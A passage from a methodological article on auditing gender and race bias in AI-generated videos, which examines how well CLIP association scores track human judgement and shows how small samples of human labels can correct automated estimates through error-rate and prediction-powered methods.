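r = 0.0053 / √(0.0473 × 0.3051) = 0.04

Removing penguins lowers the 0.67 to 0.28. Tumors and war have almost the same human rating, 1.40 and 1.39, but the effect size for war is four times that for tumors.

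Each correlation is based on only five points, however, so the estimates are very imprecise. The approximate 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.67, and from −0.87 to 0.89 for the correlation of 0.04. The ratings also differ by only 0.20 points among the pleasant subjects and 0.23 among the unpleasant ones, so even a good measure might fail to rank the subjects correctly. The ten subjects therefore can't test whether the score captures differences in degree, and the low correlations don't prove that it misses them. A better selection would include scenes that people rated as neutral or mildly pleasant.

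Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, used a more demanding test for a new association score for language models. (Caliskan also co-wrote the Sora study.) They note that no one knows the true magnitudes of a model's associations, so they give more weight to comparisons with human ratings of individual words and sentences than to results for whole groups. For 399 words with human pleasantness ratings, the Spearman correlations were 0.67 to 0.71 in three models. When they combined the words in groups of five and averaged the ratings, the correlations rose to 0.77 to 0.79.

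That increase matters for the Sora study, which correlates averages over 30 videos. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual scores, so a correlation between sets is weak evidence of how accurately CLIP scores one video. But researchers who study generated videos have an advantage over those who study language models, because raters can count the men in a set.

### The correlation with laureates

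The highest correlation in the Sora study is 0.99, between the awards' race scores and the percentage of laureates who are not Black, and it is based on seven data points. The last column of the table shows how much each award contributes to the variation in that percentage, measured by its squared distance from the mean of 97.8.

| Award | Black laureates | All laureates | Not Black | Share of the variation |
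|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 12 | 111 | 89.2% | 78% |
| Literature | 4 | 121 | 96.7% | 1% |
| Economics | 1 | 96 | 99.0% | 1% |
| Chemistry | 0 | 195 | 100% | 5% |
| Physics | 0 | 226 | 100% | 5% |
| Medicine | 0 | 229 | 100% | 5% |
| Turing Award | 0 | 79 | 100% | 5% |

Five of the seven percentages are 99 or above, and the Peace Prize alone accounts for more than three-quarters of the variation. A score that gave the Peace Prize a low value and the other six awards the same higher value would have a correlation of 0.95 with the percentages. If the score for literature were slightly lower than those for the five STEM awards, the correlation could exceed 0.99, even if the five STEM scores were identical. The percentages for those five awards differ only because of one economics laureate.

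The 0.99 correlation for race therefore shows that the Peace Prize videos had the lowest race score and that the literature videos probably had the next lowest. It can't show that the score changes in proportion to the percentage of Black laureates. The gender correlation for awards, 0.88, has a similar weakness, because the literature and peace prizes are 83 to 85 per cent male and the other five are all above 94 per cent.

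The correlation of 0.93 between gender scores and employment figures is more reliable. It covers 17 occupations, in which men's share of the workforce ranges from 4 per cent (secretaries) to 95 per cent (airline pilots). But it shows how closely the scores match the workforce, not the people in the videos.

A strong correlation can also have an unexpected source. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) used social media posts to calculate word-association scores for US metropolitan areas. The scores correlated strongly with several measures of racial animus, and controlling for social and demographic differences did not remove the link. But the researchers concluded that the link arose only through the frequency of names in the posts. In videos, clothing or age could produce a similar correlation if it varies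 with the make-up of an occupation.

### Matching similarity to human categories

Correlations don't show what a given value means to a viewer. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) came closer to showing this in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, a study of Stable Diffusion images. They generated 50 images for each of 136 prompts, such as "a front-facing photo of a person from Asia". To compare two prompts, they averaged the CLIP cosine similarity over all 2,500 pairs of images. They also matched human annotations of image pairs, in five categories, to bands of cosine similarity.

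| Human category | Cosine similarity | Width of band |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar | 0.63 to 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Somewhat similar | 0.51 to 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Neither similar nor dissimilar | 0.41 to 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Somewhat dissimilar | 0.28 to 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Very dissimilar | 0 to 0.28 | 0.28 |

Ghosh and Caliskan report a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, which would be impressive if they had fixed the bands in advance and then tested them on new ratings. But they seem to have fitted the bands to the annotations. They describe tabulating the similarities and finding which range each category was "most associated with", they mention no second set of ratings, and the bands have uneven widths. If the kappa measures agreement between the annotations and bands fitted to those same annotations, it will overstate how well the bands would do on new images. Ghosh and Caliskan don't state how many people did the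 annotating, and the kappa could instead measure agreement between two annotators, in which case it would not be evidence about CLIP.

The conclusions depend on where the cut-offs are set. Images of "a person" had an average similarity of 0.64 to images of "a man" and 0.59 to images of "a woman", so the first pair counts as very similar and the second only as somewhat similar. Moving the boundary from 0.63 to 0.65 would put both pairs in the same category.

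There is little reason to expect the bands to suit another model. *CoSy* (2024) measured how similar generated images of the same object are, using 50 types of object. With the prompt "a" followed by the object's name, the average cosine similarity was 0.85 for the generator SDXL and 0.93 for Stable Cascade. Both averages are above the highest band, and the 0.08 gap between them is nearly as wide as the middle band, even though the prompts were the same. A new embedding model would also change the cosines, so researchers would have to fit new bands for each combination of generator and embedding model.

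*Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators* (2024) applied the same similarity method to images of Indian castes and added manual qualitative checks. Such checks can catch a gross error but can't show whether 0.63 is the right boundary.

Agreement was much weaker in *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025), which compared CLIP's similarity scores with ratings from an earlier survey. People in that survey had rated how well generated artworks matched their prompts as good, neutral or bad. Their average ratings correlated with CLIP's scores at about 0.4 for every version of CLIP the study used. The task was different, since it compared images with text, and a correlation is not on the same scale as kappa. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that CLIP similarity tracks degrees of human judgement in general.

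### A test with known shares

To test magnitude directly, a researcher needs sets in which the share of men is known and covers the whole range. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) built something similar for text in *Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples*. They trained 11 versions of a language model, varying the share of training sentences about men from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, and checked whether five bias measures rose with that share. None of the five was a cosine association score. The best correlation was 0.42 for the BERT model and 0.60 for ALBERT.

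They reported only correlations, so their results don't show whether any measure could recover the percentage of sentences about men. That percentage was also known only for the training text. When it was below 20 per cent or above 80 per cent, the models' predictions were more imbalanced than the text.

Videos avoid that second problem because raters can label the output itself. For each occupation, raters would label each video in a large pool. The researcher would then draw sets of 30 videos with 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 30 men, and score each set. For race, the sets would also need to vary in their share of people who are neither European American nor African American.

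The next step is to fit a curve that converts scores into shares. The mean score is easier to use than d, because it changes in a straight line with the share of men, whatever the spread:

p = (mean score − w) / (m − w)

However, a close fit to the sets used to draw the line proves almost nothing. The average of a mixture always lies on a line between the averages of its parts, so the points would fall close to a line even if the score responded to hair length or make-up. A stronger test is whether a line fitted to some occupations gives the right shares for others. With 17 occupations, the researcher could fit the line on 16, predict the shares for the seventeenth, and repeat until each occupation has been left out once.

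The earlier doctor example, in which 28 men and 2 women had a mean score of −0.0004, shows how this test could fail. If the other occupations have m = 0.01 and w = −0.01, their line converts the doctors' score to (−0.0004 + 0.01) / 0.02, or 48 per cent men, when the true share is 93 per cent. Errors like this would appear in the limits of agreement for the left-out occupations, but a correlation calculated separately for each occupation would not show them.

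Some error would remain even with the right line. If the average scores of men and women differ by 0.021, and scores within each gender have a standard deviation of 0.0085, the estimated share for a set of 30 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The limits of agreement would then be about 14 points, or roughly four videos, either side of the true share. An estimate this accurate can distinguish a balanced set from one with 25 men, but not a set with 16 men from one with 18.

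The test should also include every set, whether or not its score is significant. Gelman and Carlin also describe Type M (magnitude) errors, in which a significant estimate exaggerates the true effect. With 30 videos, a true effect size of 0.2 has about a 17 per cent chance of reaching significance, and the significant estimates average about 0.47. Fitting a curve only to the significant sets would therefore mean using scores that are, on average, more than twice the true effect at the low end, where most of the nearly balanced sets lie.

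## Why CLIP and raters disagree about who is shown

Errors like the one for doctors begin in single videos, before any averaging over a set. Several studies have therefore compared automated labels with human labels for each image.

### Agreement on individual images

Researchers usually get a label from CLIP by comparing an image with a few sentences and choosing the sentence with the highest cosine similarity. For gender, Bansal and colleagues used three: "A photo of a person who looks like a man", the same for a woman, and one for "an uncertain gender". Their raters could answer "Can't judge". CLIP's labels matched the raters' on 78 to 85 per cent of images for gender and 67 to 78 per cent for skin colour, which the study recorded only as light or dark. Bansal and colleagues therefore used CLIP's labels for gender and human labels for skin colour.

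Even CLIP's agreement with raters on gender is weaker than it looks. For Stable Diffusion images of doctors and police officers, the bias measure averaged 0.82, so raters saw the more common gender for each job in (1 + 0.82) / 2, or 91 per cent, of the images they could judge. Always guessing that gender would have matched the raters on those images more often than CLIP matched them overall.

A year later, Seshadri and colleagues found that CLIP matched the majority label from their seven raters on 98 per cent of 200 images. The raters agreed closely with each other.

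The two studies used different images. Seshadri and colleagues used Stable Diffusion and its training photographs, while Bansal and colleagues also included two cruder generators, minDALL·E and DALL·E-mini. When the prompt asked for a person wearing a suit, a scarf or makeup, raters judged 4.7 of every 9 images from each of these two generators to be good, compared with 7.3 from Stable Diffusion. These items are also associated with gender, so a man wearing makeup gives CLIP conflicting cues.

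How a study treats uncertain cases probably matters as much. Seshadri and colleagues kept only images with a single detected face and a CLIP gender probability of at least 0.9, which removes the images CLIP is most likely to get wrong. For example, if CLIP matches raters on 98 per cent of clear images and 50 per cent of unclear ones, and a third of the images are unclear, overall agreement is 82 per cent. Dropping the unclear images raises it to 98 per cent with no change to CLIP. The Sora videos show one face on a grey background, so they are more like the images Seshadri and colleagues kept.

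People have little trouble labelling gender in newer generated images. For *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025), three researchers independently sorted pictures from DALL-E and FLUX by gender, and their labels had an intraclass correlation of about 0.93. Automated labels have improved too. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, researchers fine-tuned SigLIP, a newer model of the same type as CLIP, to label gender. Its labels matched people's for 95 per cent of the photographs in the Phase dataset and 90 per cent of those in FACET. The researchers attribute the lower figure to mistakes in FACET's labels, because several other models disagreed with those labels at a similar rate.

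In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), one reviewer agreed with 48 of 50 gender labels that DeepFace, a face-analysis program, gave to generated images. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested CLIP on 1,832 cropped faces from two recent image generators. Since no one labelled the faces by eye, the study compared CLIP's labels with the groups named in the prompts. They matched more than 99 per cent of the time for gender and 95 to 96 per cent for race.

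| Study | Images | Automated labels | Compared with | Gender | Race or skin colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Three early generators | CLIP | Three raters | 78–85% | 67–78% |
| Seshadri and colleagues | Stable Diffusion and its training photographs, filtered | CLIP | Seven raters | 98% | Not tested |
| *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* | Phase and FACET photographs | Fine-tuned SigLIP | Datasets' human labels | 95% and 90% | See below |
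| *Newer Is Not Fairer* | Generated occupations | DeepFace | One reviewer | 96% | Not tested |
| *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* | Generated faces, cropped | CLIP | Group in the prompt | Over 99% | 95–96% |

People and models can agree well on average and still differ widely on individual pictures. Dai and colleagues asked people and two vision-language models (models that answer questions about images in words) to rate how stereotypical pictures were. For race, gender, profession and age, the ratings correlated at 0.84. Yet one picture of a person driving a golf cart received an average of 4.25 from people and 0 from one of the models.

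CLIP can label gender correctly 98 per cent of the time, but the association score is near zero for doctors who nearly all look like men. This is because the labels and the score use the embedding in different ways.

### One embedding for everything in the frame

CLIP turns the face, clothing, background, pose and lighting into a single list of numbers, so any of them can change an association score, as the doctor's coat did in the earlier example. A rater asked about gender can ignore the coat, but it still affects the score, whether or not clothing reliably indicates gender.

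A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn to give unreliable features less weight. Suppose men in the reference videos average 1 and women −1 on both a face feature and a clothing feature. Within each gender, the face feature has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the clothing feature has one of 2. The difference between the averages is 2 for both features, so the score weights them equally. A man with a face value of 1 and a clothing value of −1.5 gets

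2 × 1 + 2 × (−1.5) = −1

and leans towards women. Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classifier, divides each weight by the variance within groups (assuming here that the features vary independently). The weights become 2 / 0.25 = 8 for the face and 2 / 4 = 0.5 for clothing, and the same man gets

8 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = 7.25

which puts him clearly among the men. The same embedding can therefore support accurate labels and give a misleading association score. High accuracy in the table above doesn't validate the score.

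Background may matter less than clothing. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) traced gender information inside a vision-language model. An image of an empty construction site produced almost no gender signal. Adding a man or a woman shifted the signal in the expected direction, mostly in the part of the image where the person stood. This is evidence that settings alone don't drive such measurements, but the study didn't use an association score. It also can't separate the effect of a person's face from that of their clothes, because the added figure included both.

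### Changing one feature of a face at a time

In ordinary photographs, features vary together. If women smile more often than men in a set of pictures, a difference between the groups' scores could come from the smiles rather than from gender. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* avoided this problem by using synthetic faces.

The researchers used a dataset built from 100 random faces. For each face, an image generator produced six versions, a man and a woman of each race (Asian, Black and White), keeping everything else as similar as possible. It then varied the age, smile, lighting and pose of each version, for a total of 18,000 images. Nine people rated each attribute to check that the changes had worked.

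To measure an attribute's effect, the researchers picked pairs of images that differed only in that attribute. They calculated each image's similarity to words for traits such as warmth and competence, subtracted its similarity to a neutral prompt, and recorded how far apart the two images' scores were. They repeated this for 1,000 pairs on each of eight trait dimensions.

The largest differences came from changing the starting face while keeping race, gender and everything else the same. Two faces from the same group therefore differed more than versions of one face altered to represent different groups. Smiling had a larger effect than age (p < 0.001). The effects of lighting and age did not differ significantly (p = 0.06), but this does not show that they are equal. The researchers conclude that demographic and non-demographic features cause comparable amounts of variation.

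A large effect on similarity can produce only a small effect on an association score. Lighting moved a face's similarity to favourable and unfavourable words in the same direction (r = 0.93), so subtracting one from the other would cancel much of the change. Pose had a similar effect (r = 0.79). Smiling raised similarity to favourable words and lowered similarity to unfavourable ones, so these changes would not cancel.

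Smiles are therefore a particular concern for the pleasantness results in the Sora study. If Sora showed women smiling more than men, smiling could explain part of women's higher pleasantness score. The gender scores for occupations are a different case, because the experiment compared faces with trait words, not with videos of men and women. The experiment also used only one version of CLIP.

The same study repeated its analysis on two collections of real photographs, where group differences were harder to see. Uncontrolled features in photographs can hide a demographic pattern as well as create one.

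### What an occupation adds

CLIP also associates occupations with gender. Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) tested this in *Bias Begets Bias* with CLIPScore, which measures how well a generated image matches its prompt using the cosine similarity between them. They collected pictures of male and female doctors and nurses from Google Images and compared each one with both "doctor" and "nurse".

| Prompt | Average for men | Average for women | Difference |
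|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.020 |
| Nurse | 0.772 | 0.833 | −0.061 |

Both prompts used the same pictures, so picture quality alone can't explain the scores. If the pictures of men were merely sharper or better lit, men should have scored higher for both prompts. But the test covers only two occupations, and the researchers chose the pictures by hand.

A generator can therefore get a higher CLIPScore by following stereotypes. Kuchlous and colleagues report that a model producing only male doctors and female nurses would score over 5 per cent higher than a balanced one. Their averages imply an advantage of only about 2.5 per cent, since the stereotyped model would average (0.800 + 0.833) / 2 = 0.817 and the balanced one 0.796. The 5 per cent figure fits a comparison with a model that produces only female doctors and male nurses, which would average 0.776.

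Captions probably explain much of this association. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* examined versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images. For each of more than 2,000 words for people, such as "sailor", the researchers calculated how often the accompanying images showed women and an association score based on reference images of women and men. The two measures correlated at 0.84 when the reference images came from LAION, and at 0.75 and 0.80 with images from two other datasets, so the choice of reference images changed the result even with the same words and models.

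These tests compare words with images, so they don't predict the direction of an error in a comparison between videos. The Sora doctor videos scored as too female, though one might expect them to score as too male if "doctor" lies closer to images of men.

### Averaging the frames

Videos add another mixture, because Sun and colleagues averaged 20 frames into one embedding. Kuchlous and colleagues prove a result about averaging images that applies equally to frames. Scale each frame's embedding vᵢ to length 1, and let v̄ be their average. For any reference embedding a,

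cos(v̄, a) = (mean of cos(vᵢ, a)) / |v̄|

The length |v̄| is 1 if all the frames are identical and smaller if they vary. A video's association score is therefore the mean score of its frames divided by |v̄|. This division cannot change the sign, but it increases the magnitude more when the video has more movement. The increase is about 2.5 per cent if different frames have an average cosine of 0.95 with each other, and about 27 per cent if the average is 0.60.

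Movement in the reference videos is a bigger problem, because it can shift the score away from zero even when a video's frames are equally similar to frames of men and women. Suppose this similarity is 0.78 for a doctor video. If the reference videos of men vary more, their average embeddings might have length 0.96, compared with 0.98 for women. Dividing by these lengths gives similarities of 0.78 / 0.96 = 0.813 for men and 0.78 / 0.98 = 0.796 for women, so the score is 0.017 towards men. Anyone with the Sora files could check for this by comparing the lengths, or avoid it by scoring frames before averaging.

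### Why race is harder than gender

Raters agree less about race. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, two people labelled 648 images that the researchers had already labelled automatically, using seven racial and ethnic categories and "unclear". Cohen's kappa for race was 0.654 between the two people and 0.638 on average between a person and the automated labels. The model agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other, so a better model could not remove most of the disagreement. For gender, the people and the automated labels never disagreed between male and female, only about when to answer "unclear" or "mixed".

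Some racial categories also overlap in appearance. People and the model both had trouble separating White, Latino and Middle Eastern faces, and East Asian from Southeast Asian ones. The categories themselves mix skin colour, ancestry and ethnicity. To build training data, the researchers took a million cropped images for each category, whose captions contained a related word such as a country's name. Three vision-language models all confirmed the category for 33.5 per cent of the images in the Black group and 2.7 per cent of those in the Latino group. (A caption that mentions Brazil may accompany a picture of a tourist, so not every failure is a mistake about race.)

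Reducing race to two options doesn't solve the problem. Bansal and colleagues asked raters only whether skin was light or dark but gave them no scale, so each rater had to decide where light ended and dark began. Four years later, *GLEaN* (2026) similarly separated the two tasks, using CLIP to classify gender and a separate measure to place skin tone on the Monk scale.

The training data is also less balanced for race than for gender. Of the nearly 200 million people detected in LAION-400M, automated labels classed 42 per cent as men and 35 per cent as women. They classed about 28 per cent as White, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. For more than half of the people, race was unclear from the picture. The dataset still has some 14 million images of Black people, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

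CLIP learns from captions, which often indicate a person's gender. Seshadri and colleagues found a gendered word, pronoun or name in 59.5 per cent of captions that mention an occupation. They did not count mentions of race, but captions probably mention it less often than gender, which would make CLIP less likely to encode race separately from nationality, dress or setting.

The same tools can look reliable or unreliable depending on the categories used. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* left out Latino and Middle Eastern people because classifiers often confuse them with other groups. Kappa between pairs of its three automated classifiers was 0.85 or higher. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) included Indian and Latino categories, and kappa for race between its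 three tools was only 0.37 to 0.56. Its version of the CLIP test labelled 212 of 500 White faces as Latino.

Sun and colleagues compared European Americans only with African Americans, which avoids the pairs that people and models confuse most. But a video of a Latino or Middle Eastern doctor still gets a score, and readers can't tell from the score that the person belongs to neither group.

### What the remedies give up

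Reference sets matched on occupation, such as male and female doctors for doctor videos, are the most direct way to control for clothing that comes with the job. But with 30 men and 30 women for each of the 17 occupations, gender alone would require 1,020 extra videos, more than a quarter as many as in the whole Sora study. Human raters would also have to confirm that each video matched its prompt.

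Matched sets also make scores harder to compare across occupations. If a generator dresses male and female pilots alike but male and female nurses differently, the male and female reference averages will be further apart for nurses. Nurses could then get a more extreme score than pilots even with the same share of men. Matching on occupation doesn't remove these clothing differences, so they would still affect the nurse score.

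Kuchlous and colleagues propose a version for CLIPScore that needs no extra videos. It compares an image with "male doctor" and "female doctor" and keeps the higher similarity. In their test with doctors and nurses, the result stayed roughly constant as the gender mix changed. An auditor could get an automated headcount by counting how many images are closer to each phrase. Kuchlous and colleagues acknowledge that the method can still favour one group if its images lie closer to their own phrase than the other group's images do to theirs.

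Cropping videos to the face removes most clothing and background but leaves smiles, make-up and lighting. The cropping may be one reason CLIP was highly accurate in the 2026 test. Crops can also be too small. In the LAION study, automated gender labels no longer reliably matched human labels when the shorter side of an image was below 30 pixels.

A more basic objection to face crops is that viewers see the whole person. Bansal and colleagues define the gender they measure as something people express through clothing, hair, mannerisms and makeup. If viewers perceive someone as a woman partly because of her clothes, a face crop discards evidence they use. But clothing can also lead a model to assign a gender when people would not, as the LAION classifier sometimes did when the person was mostly hidden and human labellers chose "unclear". Separate raters could label the crop and the full video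 to show how often clothing changes what people perceive, and whether a crop is an acceptable substitute.

Using several encoders guards against errors specific to one of them, but models trained on similar web data may share errors, just as raters can. Keeping only the images on which all the tools agree can also distort the share of each group, because agreement rates can differ between groups. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, all three tools agreed on 53 to 80 per cent of the images that one of them, FairFace, labelled White, Black or Asian, but on only 14 to 26 per cent of those it labelled Indian or Latino. Suppose a set contains 20 White and 10 Latino people, and the tools agree correctly on 70 per cent of the White people and 20 per cent of the Latino people. The filtered set has 14 White and 2 Latino people, so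 the White share rises from 67 to 88 per cent. It is safer to keep every video and send the disputed ones to human raters, along with a random sample of the rest to catch errors the encoders share.

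## Correcting automated results with a sample of human labels

Researchers who check an automated measurement against human labels usually report how often the two agree, then publish the automated figures unchanged. The same labels also show the direction and size of the errors. If a program labels 10,000 videos and people label 200 of them, researchers can use those 200 labels to correct the result for all 10,000.

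### From a score to a label

To estimate the share of men, a researcher first has to turn each video's association score into a label or a probability. The simplest rule is to label a video "man" when its score is above zero, but this works badly if the zero point is in the wrong place. In the earlier doctor example, men averaged 0.001 and women −0.020, with a standard deviation of 0.0085 within each gender. If the scores follow a normal curve, a cut-off at zero labels 99 per cent of the women correctly but only 55 per cent of the men. A cut-off at −0.0095, halfway between the averages, labels 89 per cent of each group correctly. Finding that cut-off requires some doctor videos that people have labelled.

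Logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome, turns the score s into a probability instead:

probability of a man = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × s))

The researcher chooses a and b to fit the human labels. In the doctor example, with equal numbers of men and women, a video that scores exactly zero has a 94 per cent chance of showing a man. Converting probabilities to labels loses information, since 0.51 and 0.99 would both become "man". *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) makes this argument about labels from language models and finds that keeping the probabilities made human-corrected estimates more precise.

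### Correcting with error rates

Sensitivity is the share of men that the program labels as men, and specificity is the share of women that it labels as women. The share of videos it labels "man" therefore includes correctly labelled men and mislabelled women:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

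Suppose a program labels 60 per cent of engineer videos "man", with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.75. The true share is (0.60 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.73, or about 48 per cent. Women are in fact a slight majority, but the program reports a male majority because it mislabels a quarter of the women and only 2 per cent of the men. With these error rates, any observed share between 50 and 61.5 per cent indicates a male majority when the true majority is female. The program still labels about 86 per cent of the videos correctly, which many researchers would accept as validation.

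Rogan and Gladen proposed the formula in epidemiology in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, applied it to image generators under the name CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement). To find the true shares, they had crowd workers label about 9,000 faces from each of two generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and collected labels for about 2,000 Stable Diffusion images in a similar way.

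Crowd workers labelled 64.2 per cent of the StyleGAN2 faces as women. A classifier with an average accuracy of about 97 per cent estimated the share at 61.0 per cent. It correctly identified 94.7 per cent of women and 98.3 per cent of men, and CLEAM uses these rates to correct the estimate to (0.610 + 0.983 − 1) / (0.947 + 0.983 − 1), or 63.8 per cent. Taking the crowd workers' figure as the true share, the relative error fell from 4.98 to 0.62 per cent. Three earlier methods for making generators fairer had reported improvements of 0.32 to 2.35 per cent, all smaller than the error CLEAM removed.

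For one prompt, "A photo with the face of an individual", human raters labelled 18.6 per cent of Stable Diffusion's images as women. CLIP's raw estimate was 20.3 per cent, and the corrected estimate was 18.7 per cent. Teo and colleagues report that the correction reduced the relative error from 9.14 to 0.05 per cent, although the rounded shares imply about 0.5 per cent.

Teo and colleagues took CLIP's error rates for CLEAM from CelebA-HQ, a set of real celebrity photographs, and found that they were close to the rates for generated faces. But celebrity portraits can't show how often CLIP mislabels someone in a white coat, so a study of occupations needs labels for its own videos. CLEAM's confidence interval also treats the error rates as exact, although they are estimates.

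Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include that second source of uncertainty. They use the same correction for language models that grade other models' answers, which is where much of the later work has been done. Write p for the observed share, t for the corrected share, and q₁ and q₀ for sensitivity and specificity. With n automated labels, and human labels for m₁ men and m₀ women, the variance of t is approximately

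[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

The 95 per cent interval is t plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this (their full version adds small adjustments). For the engineers, with 1,000 automated labels and human labels for 100 men and 100 women, the margin is 7.6 percentage points. The interval runs from about 40 to 56 per cent, so we can't tell which gender is in the majority. If we treated the error rates as exact, the margin would be 4.2 points, which is too narrow.

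A bootstrap is another way to get the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) redrew its data and its error rates 10,000 times, recalculated the corrected share each time, and took the middle 95 per cent of the results.

### Prediction-powered inference

The engineers also show that a correction can be a poor use of labels. If people had labelled 200 randomly chosen videos and the researcher had ignored the program altogether, the margin would have been 6.9 points, slightly better than 7.6. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that usually makes better use of the same labels. They trace it to survey sampling, where statisticians call it the difference estimator:

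estimate = automated share in the unlabelled videos + (human share − automated share) in the labelled sample

Suppose a program labels 60 per cent of 1,000 videos "man". In a random sample of 200 other videos from the same generator and prompt, people label 50 per cent "man" and the program labels 58 per cent "man". The program overstates the share by 8 points in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 60 + (50 − 58) = 52 per cent. This method doesn't require calculating sensitivity or specificity, and it works with probabilities as well as labels.

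The interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the automated labels / N)

Here n is the number of labelled videos and N the number of unlabelled ones. Each difference is 1 when the program labels a woman as a man, −1 when it labels a man as a woman, and 0 otherwise. If the program made 20 errors of the first kind and 4 of the second, the differences have a variance of 24/200 − 0.08² = 0.1136. The automated labels have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.1136/200 + 0.24/1,000), or 5.6 points.

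A bad classifier can make this margin wider than the one from human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes that with a weight, λ:

estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (automated share in the unlabelled videos − automated share in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the program. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that with a suitable λ its variance is no higher than that of an estimate from the human labels alone. In this example the best λ is about 0.65. The table shows the results of each method on the same data.

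| Method | Estimated share of men | 95 per cent margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated labels, uncorrected | 60% | ±3.0 |
| 200 human labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 |
| Error-rate correction | 52.6% | ±6.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 52% | ±5.6 |
| The same, with λ = 0.65 | 51.3% | ±4.9 |

The uncorrected figure has the narrowest margin and is the only one that seems to establish a male majority. The best corrected result is about as precise as one from 395 human labels, so the program's labels improved precision as much as nearly 200 more human labels would have. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction in large samples.

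### What random sampling guarantees

If every video has the same chance of receiving a human label, the average difference in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the average difference in the whole collection. This holds no matter how poor the classifier is or what causes its mistakes. A single estimate can still be far off, and about one in twenty 95 per cent intervals will miss the true value.

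The correction moves the estimate towards what the raters would have said, including any errors they share. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends this type of correction to cases where an expert has reviewed only some of the raters' labels.

The guarantee does not hold for convenience samples. Having people label only the clearest faces makes the program's error rate look too low, while having them label only the doubtful cases makes it look too high. Researchers can sample unequally if they know each video's chance of selection and weight the labels accordingly, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) recommends. Raters should also not see the program's answer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that its labelling form displayed that answer, which would pull the human labels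 towards it and hide some errors.

The error-rate correction works better than subtraction when the labelled videos have a different gender mix from the rest. For example, a program with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.80 overstates the share of men by 8 points in a sample that is half men. For an occupation that is 90 per cent men, its estimate is 88.4 per cent. Subtracting 8 points gives 80.4 per cent, which is worse than no correction, while the error-rate formula gives (0.884 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.76, or 90 per cent. Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction for this reason, but it works only if the error rates are the same in the labelled and unlabelled videos.

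### Error rates for each occupation

Error rates probably differ between occupations, because clothing and other details affect the scores. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95 across a whole study, but 0.55 and 0.99 for doctors, as with the cut-off at zero above. If 80 per cent of the doctors are men, the program classifies 44.2 per cent of the doctors as men. Correcting with the study-wide rates leaves the estimate at about 44 per cent, while correcting with the doctors' own rates gives (0.442 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.54, or 80 per cent.

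Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. Two language models answered biology questions, and a third graded the answers. The grader's Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In one comparison, using the same error rates to correct both models' scores produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. The correction divides by J, so any mistake in the error rates has a larger effect when J is small. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each group, along with the difference between groups, before trusting a comparison.

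Separate corrections need separate samples. If automated labels are plentiful, the number of human labels needed for a margin of h is about

n = 1.96² × variance of the differences / h²

With the variance of 0.1136 from the example, getting a margin of 5 points takes about 175 labels per occupation, or nearly 3,000 for 17 occupations. Using human labels alone would take about 384 per occupation when the split is near even.

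The formula gives too small a sample for very accurate classifiers. If a classifier is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the formula gives a sample of only 31 labels, but more than half of all samples of that size would contain no mistakes and make the classifier look perfect. When n labels reveal no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 10 per cent for 31 labels and 3 per cent for 100.

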